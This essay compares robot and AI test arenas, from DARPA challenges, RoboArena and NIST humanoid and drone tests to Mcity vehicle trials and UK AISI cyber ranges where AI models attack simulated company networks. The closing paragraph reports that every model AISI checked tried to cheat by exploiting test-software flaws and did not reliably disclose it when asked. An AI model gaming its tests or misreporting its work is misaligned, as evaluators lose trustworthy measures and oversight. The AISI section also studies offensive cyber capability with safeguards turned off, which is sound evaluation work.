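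*Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (Tao, 2026) describes a more recent contest that interrupts the robot instead, a household event in Beijing with 38 teams. While the robot is tidying, folding clothes or doing laundry, a voice tells it to take in a parcel. It has to stop, bring the parcel inside and go back to its chores. If a person intervenes, the organisers treat the whole run as remote control and halve its weight, so letting an operator deal with the interruption lowers the team's score.

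### Falls and operator errors

The Finals became famous for videos of robots falling over. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (2018), by Christopher Atkeson and colleagues, collected teams' own accounts of what went wrong. Operator errors were a major cause of failure, even among the strongest teams. Slow walking did not prevent falls, and few robots steadied themselves on railings or walls as a person would. Almost none could get up after a fall, with the exception of Tartan Rescue's CHIMP, which had tracks on its limbs.

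Atkeson and colleagues concluded that better interaction between operators and robots would be the most cost-effective way to improve performance. They relied on self-reports, and a team might find it easier to admit to a wrong command than to a badly designed robot. But *Analysis of Human-Robot Interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (2017), by Adam Norton and colleagues, also found that the way teams controlled their robots mattered, and it was based on outside observation of 20 teams in their control rooms and all 23 on the course. Teams tended to do better when they divided the work sensibly between operator and robot, and when their displays combined data from several sensors. The teams differed in so many ways that this correlation cannot establish how much any one display helped.

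Atkeson's own team, WPI-CMU, had no falls or rescues and scored 14 of a possible 16 points over its two runs. It finished seventh because DARPA counted only each team's better run. A fire department might have preferred WPI-CMU's robot to one that performed very well on one day and fell on the other. IHMC's robot fell while waving to the crowd after its perfect run, and the fall did not affect its score.

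Luck can also greatly affect the best score from two runs. A robot that completes each task 80% of the time, independently of the others, has a 17% chance of completing all eight in one run and a 31% chance of doing so at least once in two. A perfect score at the Finals was therefore good evidence that a robot could do the tasks but weak evidence that it would do them all again.

### Searching an unseen course

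In the Subterranean Challenge, teams sent groups of robots underground to look for objects such as backpacks, mobile phones and heated mannequins standing in for survivors. A team scored a point for each object if it reported the right type and located it to within five metres. Each team could make only a limited number of reports, so guessing was risky. One person supervised the robots from outside the course, and nobody could go in to help them.

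Under the five-metre rule, a robot's map mattered as much as its camera. Satellite positioning does not work underground, so a robot has to estimate its position from its own movements and sensors. An error of 1% of the distance travelled would put it five metres off after 500 metres. The robots also had to send each report out through rock and concrete, so some teams had them drop small radio relays along the way.

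DARPA changed the setting for each event. It held the first in a research mine near Pittsburgh in August 2019, and the second in an unfinished nuclear power plant in Washington state in February 2020. The cave event took place only in simulation because of the pandemic. The final, in September 2021, combined tunnels, urban spaces and caves in a former limestone mine under Louisville, Kentucky.

Eight teams competed with physical robots in the final, where they had an hour to find 40 objects. CERBERUS, an international team that relied heavily on four-legged robots, and Australia's CSIRO Data61 both scored 23. CERBERUS won because it had made its last scoring report earlier. MARBLE came third with 18, followed by Explorer with 17, CoSTAR with 13 and CTU-CRAS-NORLAB with 7. Coordinated Robotics and Robotika scored 2 each.

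The three teams that had led both earlier physical events finished outside the top three:

| Team | Mine, 2019 | Power plant, 2020 | Final, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explorer | 25 points (1st) | 11 points (2nd) | 17 points (4th) |
| CoSTAR | 11 points (2nd) | 16 points (1st) | 13 points (5th) |
| CTU-CRAS-NORLAB | 10 points (3rd) | 10 points (3rd) | 7 points (6th) |

Teams could score up to 40 points at each event. The changes in rank suggest that success in one unfamiliar place was a limited guide to success in the next. If DARPA had kept using the same mine, Explorer's lead might have looked permanent. But other teams also improved their robots between events, and luck played a part, so we can't tell from the table how much the new course affected the rankings.

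### The price of secrecy

The prize in Louisville depended on a single one-hour run. Even if we treat the 40 objects as independent repetitions, two equally good teams would differ by at least five points, the gap between second and third place, about 31% of the time. The true uncertainty is larger because, as in NIST's silo and trailer scenarios, one fault can make a team fail on many objects.

More runs would have reduced this uncertainty but also shown teams the course. After one run, a team can plan around the dead ends, and after several it is practising on the test. AI evaluators who keep their questions secret face the same problem. DARPA dealt with it by using a new site each time. This is expensive and makes scores from different years hard to compare, so Explorer's fall from 25 points to 17 does not mean that its robots got worse.

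An unseen course also makes failures harder to diagnose. When a team misses an object, its robot may not have reached the right room, or it may have overlooked the object, mapped it in the wrong place or lost contact before reporting it. NIST's standard tests would measure most of these abilities separately, but DARPA's score measures how well they worked together, so a developer has to search the robot's recordings to find out which one failed.

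A separate virtual competition avoided part of the trade-off between secrecy and repetition. Teams chose simulated robots from a catalogue and submitted software that had to run without human help. DARPA could run it several times on several hidden courses before the teams learned anything about them. Dynamo won the virtual final, and CTU-CRAS-NORLAB came second, although it was only sixth with physical robots. In the virtual competition, it did not have to keep real machines working, but it had no human supervisor to correct mistakes. Repeated simulation can therefore rank software more precisely without showing which team would do best in a real cave.

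The simulated courses are still online, so they are good for practice but no longer test how a robot handles an unknown place. An easier approach is to publish the type of task and hide the details. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which AI models control a simulated humanoid on ten household and industrial tasks. Each model gets five practice episodes per task and may keep only its notes and code. It is then scored on ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details, so a program that only recorded a shelf's position during practice should fail when the shelf moves.

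### RoboArena: each tester chooses the task

Another way to stop developers from rehearsing is to have no fixed tasks. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RoboArena* with seven "policies", learned controllers that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Testers at seven universities used the same type of robot arm but arranged their own scenes and wrote their own instructions.

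A comparison works as follows:

1. A central server picks two policies at random and gives the tester only their network addresses, not their names.
2. The tester sets up a scene and writes an instruction.
3. The robot attempts the task with one policy. The tester then restores the scene as closely as possible and runs the other.
4. The tester gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, says which was better and explains why.

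The scene must stay the same only for these two attempts, so laboratories do not need to copy each other's tables or lighting. Dasari similarly addresses disagreement between laboratories by having each compare systems locally. In *Robotics Standards and Performance Measurement*, Norton (2025) asks whether such local results can ever support global comparisons through standard test methods.

RoboArena's answer is statistical. In the standard model for turning paired comparisons into a ranking, each policy has an ability θ, and the chance that policy A beats policy B is

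P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

Two equally able policies each win half the time, and a policy whose ability is one unit higher wins 73% of the time. But a very easy or very hard task is little help in judging which policy is better, and some policies are good only at certain tasks. Atreya and colleagues therefore extended the model to estimate how difficult different groups of tasks are, both overall and for each policy.

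RoboArena collected 612 comparisons between pairs of policies. To check the resulting ranking, testers also ran the other five policies on each task, for a total of 4,284 attempts. This produced a fuller ranking of all seven policies by average progress. RoboArena's ranking matched the fuller one better than a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy did. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good match.

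This check favours RoboArena somewhat, because the fuller ranking used the same scenes and testers as the comparisons, while the conventional evaluation was used to predict results on tasks it did not include. The experiment shows that a few comparisons can stand in for many on the same mixture of tasks, but not that the mixture resembles the work a robot would do in a household or factory. Atreya and colleagues also acknowledge that letting testers choose their tasks makes it hard to change one condition at a time, as NIST does when it turns off the lights on a stepfield.

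By 17 July 2026, RoboArena had grown to 3,883 evaluation sessions and 10,783 attempts, according to Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026). Teams earn tests of their own policies by testing other people's, which helps sustain the system but gives competitors a role in the scoring.

*Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* (Pertsch, June 2026) reported evidence of manipulation and said that the organisers had changed their procedures. According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams volunteered as testers but often left their assigned comparisons unfinished. The leaderboard now marks policies with few results.

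Unfinished comparisons would bias the ranking if testers abandoned the ones that their own policy was losing. Hiding the names may not prevent this, because under the original design each team hosts its policy on its own server, and a dishonest tester could check whether that server was receiving requests. Neither account shows that anyone did this. The organisers could reduce the risk by never assigning testers their own policies and by publishing how many comparisons each tester dropped.

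Central testing removes this opportunity. NVIDIA's staff run every evaluation in the company's simulated RoboLab benchmark, although this limits how many policies they can include. NVIDIA reports that RoboLab's rankings correlate strongly with RoboArena's. This is some reassurance that manipulation of results has not overturned RoboArena's overall order, but one team could still have risen undeservedly despite the strong correlation.

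Atreya and colleagues thought in 2025 that developers were unlikely to over-optimise for the ranking because robots still performed poorly. That argument is weaker now. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks and finds that the share of tasks the best policy completed at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in three months. Nine of its ten highest-ranked policies came out in that period. Playground sells evaluations, so it benefits from interest in rapid progress. However, RoboArena's testers can respond to improving robots by choosing harder tasks, without waiting for a new edition of the test.

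### NIST's proposed minimum for humanoids

Humanoid robots are now on sale, but Aaron Prather, who directs ASTM's robotics programme, says in The Robot Report that there is still no agreed way to measure what they can do. "Marketing videos have filled the gap," he adds. Bomb squads had much the same problem when buying robots twenty years ago. NIST considers the DARPA Robotics Challenge the last rigorous comparison of humanoids.

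In April 2026, NIST proposed a compact set of tasks that any commercial humanoid should be able to do, whether it works in a factory, a home or a hospital. They cover four kinds of ability:

- basic movement and handling of objects
- walking and handling objects together
- controlling the whole body while working in a confined space
- a small amount of reasoning about the task and the surroundings

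Most of the tasks come from NIST's standard tests, so their apparatus and metrics have already been used for years with other robots. Norton lists response-robot tests of mobility, dexterity, sensors, endurance and mapping that could also apply to humanoids. But humanoids have weaknesses that tracked robots don't, such as falling over when shoved. An ASTM committee is still developing a test for this, to replace informal demonstrations in which someone kicks a robot or pushes it with a hockey stick. Established tests may also need revising for a new type of machine, since the industrial repeatability standard gave inconsistent results on a humanoid.

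NIST plans to build a limited number of apparatuses and give them to participating American manufacturers and established regional test centres. Anyone else can build one from the published designs. A manufacturer can run the tests itself or have its robot tested at NIST or another site. Before sharing any results, NIST and the manufacturer will agree on how to protect intellectual property and whether to identify the robot. NIST will then combine the results to show the state of the art.

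These terms should encourage companies to take part, since a poor result need not embarrass them in public. They also make selective reporting possible. NIST has not explained how it would check tests that manufacturers run on their own premises, or whether manufacturers must report failed trials. One possible method comes from a related project, ManipulationNet, in which teams anywhere in the world use their own robots to run the same handling tasks, such as putting a peg into smaller and smaller holes. NIST says an AI system scores the attempts, and experts, including two NIST researchers, check its scores.

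The focus on American manufacturers limits what the combined results can show. Saidi, in *The NIST Measurement Science for Robotics and Autonomous Systems (MSRAS) Program*, cites an estimate that about 90% of the world's humanoids come from China, so a summary based only on American machines would leave out most humanoids.

The benchmark has made little public progress since April. In June 2026, Saidi, who manages the NIST programme, listed it among current and future activities, but NIST does not appear to have published any results from it. He also listed a new humanoid competition at a conference in Santa Clara, California, from 6 to 9 December 2026. Humanoid.guide's *IEEE Humanoids 2026 puts factory labor at center of agenda* expects 10 to 15 teams to attempt a circuit of mobility, handling and reasoning tasks. These categories resemble NIST's, so the event could show whether the proposed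 minimum is too easy or too hard, even if the tasks differ. Teams can score with remotely controlled robots, but will earn more points with autonomous ones.

### What a minimum tells a buyer

A test of minimum ability is most useful when a robot fails it. If a humanoid cannot open an ordinary door, a hospital can reject it without testing anything else. A pass means only that the robot is worth testing further, because the hospital's doors may be heavier than the one in the test and its corridors may be full of people.

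China has begun to set pass marks for humanoid robots, which NIST has not done. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that the country's first six national humanoid standards take effect in April 2027. They call for a robot to walk at least 1 metre per second on flat ground without a load, and to succeed in at least 90% of attempts to pick up a rigid object with one arm, or 85% for soft or fragile objects. E Lei, who led the standards work at the centre that drafted the section on movement, calls these figures a minimum.

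A buyer also needs to know how many attempts such a percentage is based on. Under the binomial calculation that NIST uses, a robot would have to pick up 16 objects in a row to show 90% reliability with 80% confidence. Nine successes out of ten would match the required percentage but be much weaker evidence. Even 90% may be far too low for the job. A robot that handles 500 parcels a day at that rate would drop or miss about 50 of them.

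Once most robots pass, a minimum standard no longer helps buyers choose between them. NIST could keep the test useful for longer by recording speed and reliability as well as completion, or by adding harder settings, as it does for response robots. Buyers should also ask whether the robot worked alone, because if a skilled operator controlled it remotely, a factory would have to pay for that operator too.

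Combined results are even less help with a particular purchase. If 9 out of 12 unnamed robots climb the stairs, a buyer learns that stair climbing is a reasonable requirement, but not whether the robot they are considering is one of the nine. Saidi credits NIST's work with informing more than $300 million of robot purchases by other agencies. In NIST's tests for the military, the sponsor's charts named every robot. A humanoid buyer who wants the same information could ask the manufacturer for its scores and trial records, or build the published apparatus and have the robot repeat the tasks before paying.

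## Certification arenas for operators and vehicles

Some tests are used to decide who may operate a machine, or whether the machine may operate at all. A police department can ground an officer who fails a flying test, and a government could keep a self-driving car off public roads if it fails its test. Other test results are not binding, so a hospital can buy a humanoid robot whatever its scores are. To be binding, a test needs a pass mark, someone with the authority to enforce it and a rule for how long a pass lasts.

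### Drone lanes made of buckets

NIST's basic drone course, the Open Test Lane, has four wooden stands along a straight line, each holding five white buckets. One bucket points straight up and the other four tilt outwards at 45 degrees. A green ring inside each bucket is fully visible only when the drone is in the right place with its camera pointing the right way. According to NIST's *Open Test Lane and Related Scenarios* (2022), a lane takes two to three hours to build. The stands can be 3, 6 or 9 metres apart, and the drone flies higher when they are farther apart.

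The lane has five flight paths:

- Position: hover steadily, make basic manoeuvres and land accurately
- Traverse: fly sideways along the line in both directions
- Orbit: circle the stands at two altitudes
- Spiral: inspect objects from any distance and height
- Recon: fly fast laps over the line and stop to hover over objects

Each path has 20 alignments and a maximum of 100 points. In the five-minute version, the pilot takes one photo per alignment and earns 5 points for an unbroken ring or 1 for a broken one. A landing earns 5 points if the centre of the drone is inside a 60 cm circle, or 1 point if only a propeller motor is.

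The ten-minute version adds an eye test. Each bucket has five C-shaped rings of decreasing size at the bottom, each with a gap facing one of eight directions. The pilot earns a point for each gap read correctly, and someone who guessed every gap would average 12.5 points out of 100. NIST tells pilots to practise many times before a trial. It also publishes the stickers and a 2023 score sheet with an answer key, so a pilot could memorise the gaps without being able to see them. Turning the stickers before a trial would prevent this.

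### Who requires a pass

The US government does not require pilots to pass these tests. Vertical Aviation International's *Raising the Bar for sUAS* explains that the federal exam for drone pilots has no practical part, so there is no national standard for flying skill. NIST cannot require the tests itself because it has no regulatory powers. On one slide, it suggests the basic lane, with a question mark, as a skills test for the federal certificate.

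NIST reports that NFPA 2400, the National Fire Protection Association's voluntary standard for public-safety drones, includes ten of the tests as measures of whether a pilot can do the job. A voluntary ASTM training guide for drone pilots also refers to the tests. Police in San Antonio and Montgomery County have training facilities with NIST's lanes, and the Canadian Police College has trained pilots on them. There appears to be no common standard for passing, and NIST lets each organisation set its own passing score and time limit.

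NIST's *Pocket Guide for Aerial Drones* (2023) explains how a department can design its own credential. The department chooses a lane, a time limit and a minimum score, such as 40%, 60% or 80% of an expert's. It also decides whether pilots fly in daylight or darkness, and whether they may watch the drone or must turn their backs and rely on the screen. A chief who borrows a pilot from another department needs to know these settings, because one certificate could require 40% in daylight with the drone in view and another could require 80% at night from the screen alone.

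A single five-minute trial is also weak evidence for a credential. Suppose an expert aligns with all 20 buckets and a department requires 80% of that, or 16. A pilot who gets each alignment right 70% of the time would reach 16 in about 24% of trials, and at least once in two trials 42% of the time. If the department instead required 80 of 100 alignments across all five paths, which would take 25 minutes of flying, the same pilot would pass about 2% of the time.

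### Scoring operators against an expert

For ground robots, NIST scores an operator's rate of completing tasks as a percentage of the rate of an expert the developer chose. If the expert completes 20 tasks in 10 minutes and a trainee completes 9 in the same time, the trainee scores 45%.

NIST gives three example bands for a future certification scheme: novice from 0 to 39%, proficient from 40 to 79% and expert from 80 to 100%. The trainee with 45% would be proficient. But each community of users sets its own threshold, and a bomb squad might reasonably demand more than 40% from someone who will handle live explosives.

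An operator's score as a percentage of an expert's on the same robot measures how well the operator uses that robot, which is useful for training but can mislead a commander. Suppose an expert completes 20 tasks in 10 minutes on one robot and 10 on a slower one. An operator who scores 60% on the slower robot completes 6 tasks, while one who scores 40% on the faster robot completes 8. A department that cares about finishing the job should set a minimum number of tasks as well as a percentage.

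NIST also allows departments to compare pilots with an average. Its three-day drone course ends with timed trials, and the average scores can help set a passing threshold. But if a whole class flies badly, the average falls and weak pilots can pass more easily.

NIST calls remote operation a set of "very perishable skills". If the trainee who completed 9 tasks goes several months without practice and then completes only 7, the score falls from 45% to 35%, back into the novice band. The trainee would still hold a certificate marked "proficient". Only another test can reveal the decline, and NIST's tests are short enough to repeat often. Ten ground-robot tests take an hour or two, and more than 250 bomb technicians have used them.

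NIST does not appear to recommend a standard interval between tests. A department could set its own by retesting operators monthly at first and seeing how quickly their scores drop. It should also retest them when it buys a new robot or changes the control unit, because the old scores are percentages of an expert's performance on different equipment.

### The Fukushima Robot Test Field

Fukushima Prefecture opened the much larger Fukushima Robot Test Field in 2020 as part of its recovery from the 2011 earthquake and nuclear accident. The site covers about 50 hectares in the coastal city of Minamisoma and has a second runway about 13 km away in Namie. The Fukushima Innovation Coast Promotion Organization, a public-interest foundation, describes four areas: one for drones, one for infrastructure inspection and disaster response, one for underwater robots, and a development base. The drone area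 includes a netted airfield and a wind tunnel.

Its users include four fire departments that held a joint drill there, an engineering firm that checked a tunnel-inspection system, and a Tokyo hospital that tried delivering blood by drone, according to the foundation's *Key Field*. NEDO's *Successful interconnection test of a drone traffic management system* reports that 29 operators shared the airspace in a test of air traffic control for drones, reaching a density of 100 flights per square kilometre per hour. Operators also train in an indoor water tank to use the underwater cameras on robots that help dismantle the Fukushima Daiichi reactors, according to CLAIR's *A one-of-a-kind testing field*.

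The foundation says the Fukushima field evaluates robots' performance and trains their operators, but no qualification appears to depend on its tests. Japan has a national certificate for drone pilots. Candidates take a knowledge test, practical tests and a medical examination through a designated agency, according to the transport ministry, MLIT. That agency could use the field as a venue, but the certificate would still come from the national system.

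A fire department that trains at the Fukushima test field can learn a lot about its robot without receiving a pass or fail result that others must accept. The field was due to receive standard tests from the 2017 RoboCup championship. If it uses them, visitors could also compare their robots with those tested elsewhere.

### Mcity's fixed driving test

The University of Michigan built Mcity, a small artificial town for testing self-driving cars, with the state transportation department and companies. It opened in July 2015. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-part safety assessment that the university's researchers have since developed.

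The first part, once called the Driver Licensing Test and now the Behavioral Competency Test, resembles a human driving test. It covers 14 skills, such as turning left across traffic and stopping for a pedestrian. To test how a car reacts when another cuts in front of it, the researchers extracted 11,701 real examples from a driving dataset. They calculated how hard the car would have to brake in each possible situation and compared this with human braking. They left out trivial and impossible cases, and chose more cases from the dangerous end of the range.

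This produced 36 cases for cutting in and 783 for all 14 skills. The car attempts each case three times. It fails a skill if it collides in any attempt, and it fails the whole test if it fails any skill.

Liu and colleagues attach 95% confidence to a pass, but this differs from the confidence in NIST's robot trials because they assume that a car that handles one case will also handle similar ones. In the cutting-in example, they set the chance of a hidden failure in a similar case to zero. Without this assumption, 108 attempts with no collision would rule out only collision rates above about 2.7% at 95% confidence, if the attempts were independent and equally risky.

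*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, passed 6 of the 14 skills in simulation. It collided in about 3% of unprotected left turns and in 79% of cases where a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, yet both count as a fail. It was also too cautious in most of the skills it passed. For example, it overreacted to 81% of the cars that cut in, which could cause a rear-end crash.

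Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla Model 3 with its Full Self-Driving software on the real track, using a dummy car and a dummy child on low robotic platforms. The Tesla passed all ten cases, which covered two skills. Under NIST's rule, ten repetitions without a failure would show 80% reliability with 80% confidence, which is far too low for avoiding children. They present the track runs only as a demonstration that the method works with real cars.

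### Random traffic

In the second part, the Driving Intelligence Test, the car drives laps through simulated traffic that changes every time. Ordinary traffic would be too safe for this test. Michigan drivers crash about once every 333,000 miles, so a simulator could run for a very long time before a crash occurred.

The researchers therefore make dangerous behaviour more common and correct for it afterwards. At each risky moment, the simulator picks the nearby car most likely to cause a crash and makes it more likely to do something dangerous. The estimated chance of a crash per lap is

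(1/n) × Σ (Pᵢ / Qᵢ) × cᵢ

where n is the number of laps, Pᵢ is how likely the events of lap i are in normal traffic, Qᵢ is how likely they are in the altered traffic, and cᵢ is 1 if the car crashed and 0 if it didn't. If the simulator makes a sequence of events 1,000 times more common, a crash in that sequence counts as only a thousandth of a crash.

After about 3,500 laps, Liu and colleagues estimated that Autoware would crash once every 332 miles, about 1,000 times as often as a human driver. The estimate depends on how realistic the simulated drivers are. The simulated drivers' overall crash rate was within 3% of Michigan's real rate, but this is only a limited check because the researchers had adjusted the drivers' errors to match real crash statistics. Even if the estimate for Autoware were off by a considerable amount, it would still crash more often than human drivers.

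A more important limitation is that the researchers gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users, so the test measured its decisions but not its cameras and other sensors. A complete car could do worse because it would have to detect other road users itself.

Random traffic makes the test harder to rehearse, which Liu and colleagues cite as a protection against gaming. But their traffic simulator is open source, so a developer could train a car on millions of similar laps, and the car might learn habits of the simulated drivers that real people don't share.

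The random test also found a fault that a fixed test would probably have missed. In one small roundabout, Autoware froze when another car was in a particular position relative to it. The researchers reported the bug, and Autoware's developers fixed it.

### No licence to withhold

Mcity has no authority to keep a car off the road. American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and there is no federal driving test for automated cars. Mcity's director, Henry Liu, called for a compulsory test in 2024 (Fortune, 2024). In February 2026, he asked Congress to fund a national assessment programme that "would not regulate technology" but would produce better evidence (Mcity, 2026).

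The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, has begun work on its own tests. In its entry in the government's list of planned rules, published through the Office of Management and Budget, the agency acknowledges that there is "no uniform approach" to assessing autonomous vehicles and that developers face a patchwork of state laws. NHTSA planned to ask for public comments in October 2026. Jonathan Morrison, who leads the agency, says in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that he wants to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends.

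Morrison wants a manufacturer to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. A fixed test suits that aim better than random traffic, because a crash rate estimated from random laps always has some statistical error. A car close to the limit could pass one month and fail the next even if the car hadn't changed. But a fixed test covers only the situations its designers thought of. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, recently recalled thousands of cars after some drove through construction zones at speed, and its cars have repeatedly failed to stop for school buses. Neither situation is among Mcity's 14 skills, so a car could pass all 14 and still have both problems.

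### Independence and retesting

| | NIST's drone lanes | Fukushima field | Mcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | Each department owns the lane it builds from NIST's plans. | Fukushima Prefecture established it, and a public-interest foundation runs it. | The University of Michigan, which built it with the state and companies. |
| Who pays? | The Department of Homeland Security sponsors the test designs. Departments pay for their own lanes. | Mainly public bodies, as far as published accounts show. | The university and its public and private partners. |
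| Who sets the threshold? | Each department. | Each user, for its own purposes. | Mcity's researchers, who allow no collisions in the fixed test. |
| What happens after a failure? | The department decides whether to ground or retrain the pilot. | The user decides what to repair or practise. | The developer can fix the software but faces no legal penalty. |
| What happens after a change? | The department decides whether to retest. | No general retesting rule appears to exist. | No retest is compulsory. |

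A police department that tests its own pilots has a reason to be lenient, especially when it is short of pilots. NIST's scoring makes leniency easier to detect, because the alignment photos remain after the flight and someone from another department can rescore them. Departments could also exchange examiners.

Mcity is more independent of the companies it tests. In the fixed test, the researchers attach only a satellite positioning device to the car and need no data from the manufacturer, so they could test any car they can buy. But in the random test, someone has to feed simulated traffic into the car's software or sensors, which would probably require the manufacturer's help for a commercial car. Mcity also depends partly on industry partners, and if it ever issued licences, it would have to show that those partners had no influence over the results.

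Commercial developers already appear willing to take the fixed test. Mcity has put a range of their systems through it and found faults that required software changes, according to its article in The Hill. Developers might be less willing if a failure could stop them from selling their cars.

Software updates make retesting more urgent for cars than for most robots, because one update can change how thousands of cars drive overnight. Scores can therefore become outdated quickly. The Autoware results published in October 2026, for example, probably describe software that was already at least 17 months old, because *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) had reported the same crash rate and the same six passes in May 2025.

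Repeating every test after every update would be slow, because the random test took about 936 hours even with several cloud servers. A regulator could require the fixed test after each update and the random test only after major ones, much as NIST gives an improved robot a smaller selection of tests. The risk is that a fault like the roundabout bug, if introduced in a minor update, could go unnoticed until the next random test.

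## The UK AI Security Institute's simulated company networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network where people can practise or test attacks without harming a real one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds ranges for testing AI models. These ranges are the closest AI counterpart to a robot arena. Testers put a model on the network, give it a goal and measure how far it gets.

### How a range measures a model

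AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a small company with weak defences. The model starts with access to the network and has to work through several computers to reach a protected database. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the whole attack would take a person about 20 hours.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack's 32 steps as grouped into nine milestones. A model that never reaches the database still gets a score for the milestones it passed. A simple program called a scaffold passes the model's commands to the network and returns the results. The model gets a standard set of security-testing tools and a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes.

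Each run is a repetition in the robot testers' sense, and AISI has usually made five or ten runs per model at the full budget. The steps within a run are not separate repetitions, because a model that gets stuck early never attempts the later ones. Searches of NIST's missile silo had the same problem, as did AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower in April 2026 because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily show weakness against industrial equipment.

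The scaffold and the token budget also affect the score. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that cheap additional software then closed the gap between the models. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached 100 million tokens, so a larger budget would probably have raised its score. A range score therefore describes a model, a scaffold and a budget together, much as a robot's score describes one configuration and its operator.

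### Results from April to December 2026

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of its 10 runs. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with 16. Later models completed the ranges more often:

| Reported | Range | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Spring | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 |
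| May | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The two figures for GPT-5.5 come from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* and from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which does not explain the change.

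The rise from three successes to six for Mythos Preview is, on its own, weak evidence that the newer version is better. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still have had at least six of their nine combined successes about 18% of the time. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. Because both are versions of the same model, evaluators need to record the exact version they test, as robot testers do.

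AISI then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The network has separate sections for office work, management and research (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that blocks suspicious programs on each computer. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for the model to find, but AISI planted none in Zero Energy. The model started without a login and had to gain administrative control of the research section.

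AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models reached the goal in every completed run without human help. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating of both models' cyber capability.

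EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Leaving that run out is consistent with NIST's practice of not blaming a robot when administrators pause a trial to replace a safety rope.

Twelve successes in a row are good evidence of reliability on this network, since a model with 80% reliability would manage it only 7% of the time. Twelve failures in a row are harder to interpret, because a model that breaks in on one attempt in five would also fail 12 times in a row 7% of the time, and an attacker who can pay for many attempts needs only one success.

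Thirty runs, the number in a full NIST trial, would cost only about $5,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run. Testers can also save time by running copies of a network side by side. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and some of its 12 runs must have overlapped, because they would not have fitted into four days one after another. However, to estimate what share of other companies' networks the model could break into, AISI would need to test it on more networks, not just run it more times on Zero Energy.

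### A router error, no defenders and no safeguards

AISI intended the models to break into the company's outward-facing computers first, but it misconfigured a router, which let them reach protected internal services directly. The models' success therefore shows that they could take over the research section from this better starting position, not that they could have reached that position themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed, so the error probably does not explain the difference between the models. Rerunning the test on a corrected network would show how much the error helped.

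NIST's reviews could also miss a badly built stepfield, but anyone with the plans and a tape measure can check one. A network is harder to check because it can have thousands of settings, and the models being tested will search those settings for flaws much more thoroughly than a robot searches a stepfield for loose posts.

Zero Energy also had no active defenders. Its computers ran automated protection, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or shut the intruder out. The score therefore measures whether a model can get in when nobody responds. The median run took 15 hours, which would have given a competent security team plenty of time to notice something, although many companies have nobody watching overnight. The Last Ones was more lenient, with no defensive tools and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm, so a model that took many such actions could score as well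 as one that avoided them.

The third condition was that OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off. This suits a test of capability, but the score does not measure what a member of the public could achieve with the released model. Evaluators would have to test the safeguards separately to learn that. The result is more relevant to someone who gets around the safeguards or has access to a version without them.

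Zorz lists other differences from a real company. AISI turned off one Windows security feature because it worked badly in the simulation, and the computers lacked the latest security updates. The network was small and used no cloud services, which most organisations rely on. Some differences make the test harder, because real companies have forgotten old machines and employees who make mistakes, and Zero Energy had neither.

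AISI acknowledges that better scaffolds, bigger budgets or a human guiding the model could improve the results, so Zero Energy may understate what a skilled attacker could do with the models. It may also overstate how well the models would do against a well-defended company, so no single correction to the score would account for both errors.

### Shortcuts and impossible tasks

Everyone can see when a robot leaves the test apparatus, but an AI model can leave the intended task without anyone noticing, for example by exploiting a flaw in the test software instead of solving the problem. AISI calls this cheating and found that every model it checked had attempted it. When the models were asked about it, their answers did not reliably disclose it.

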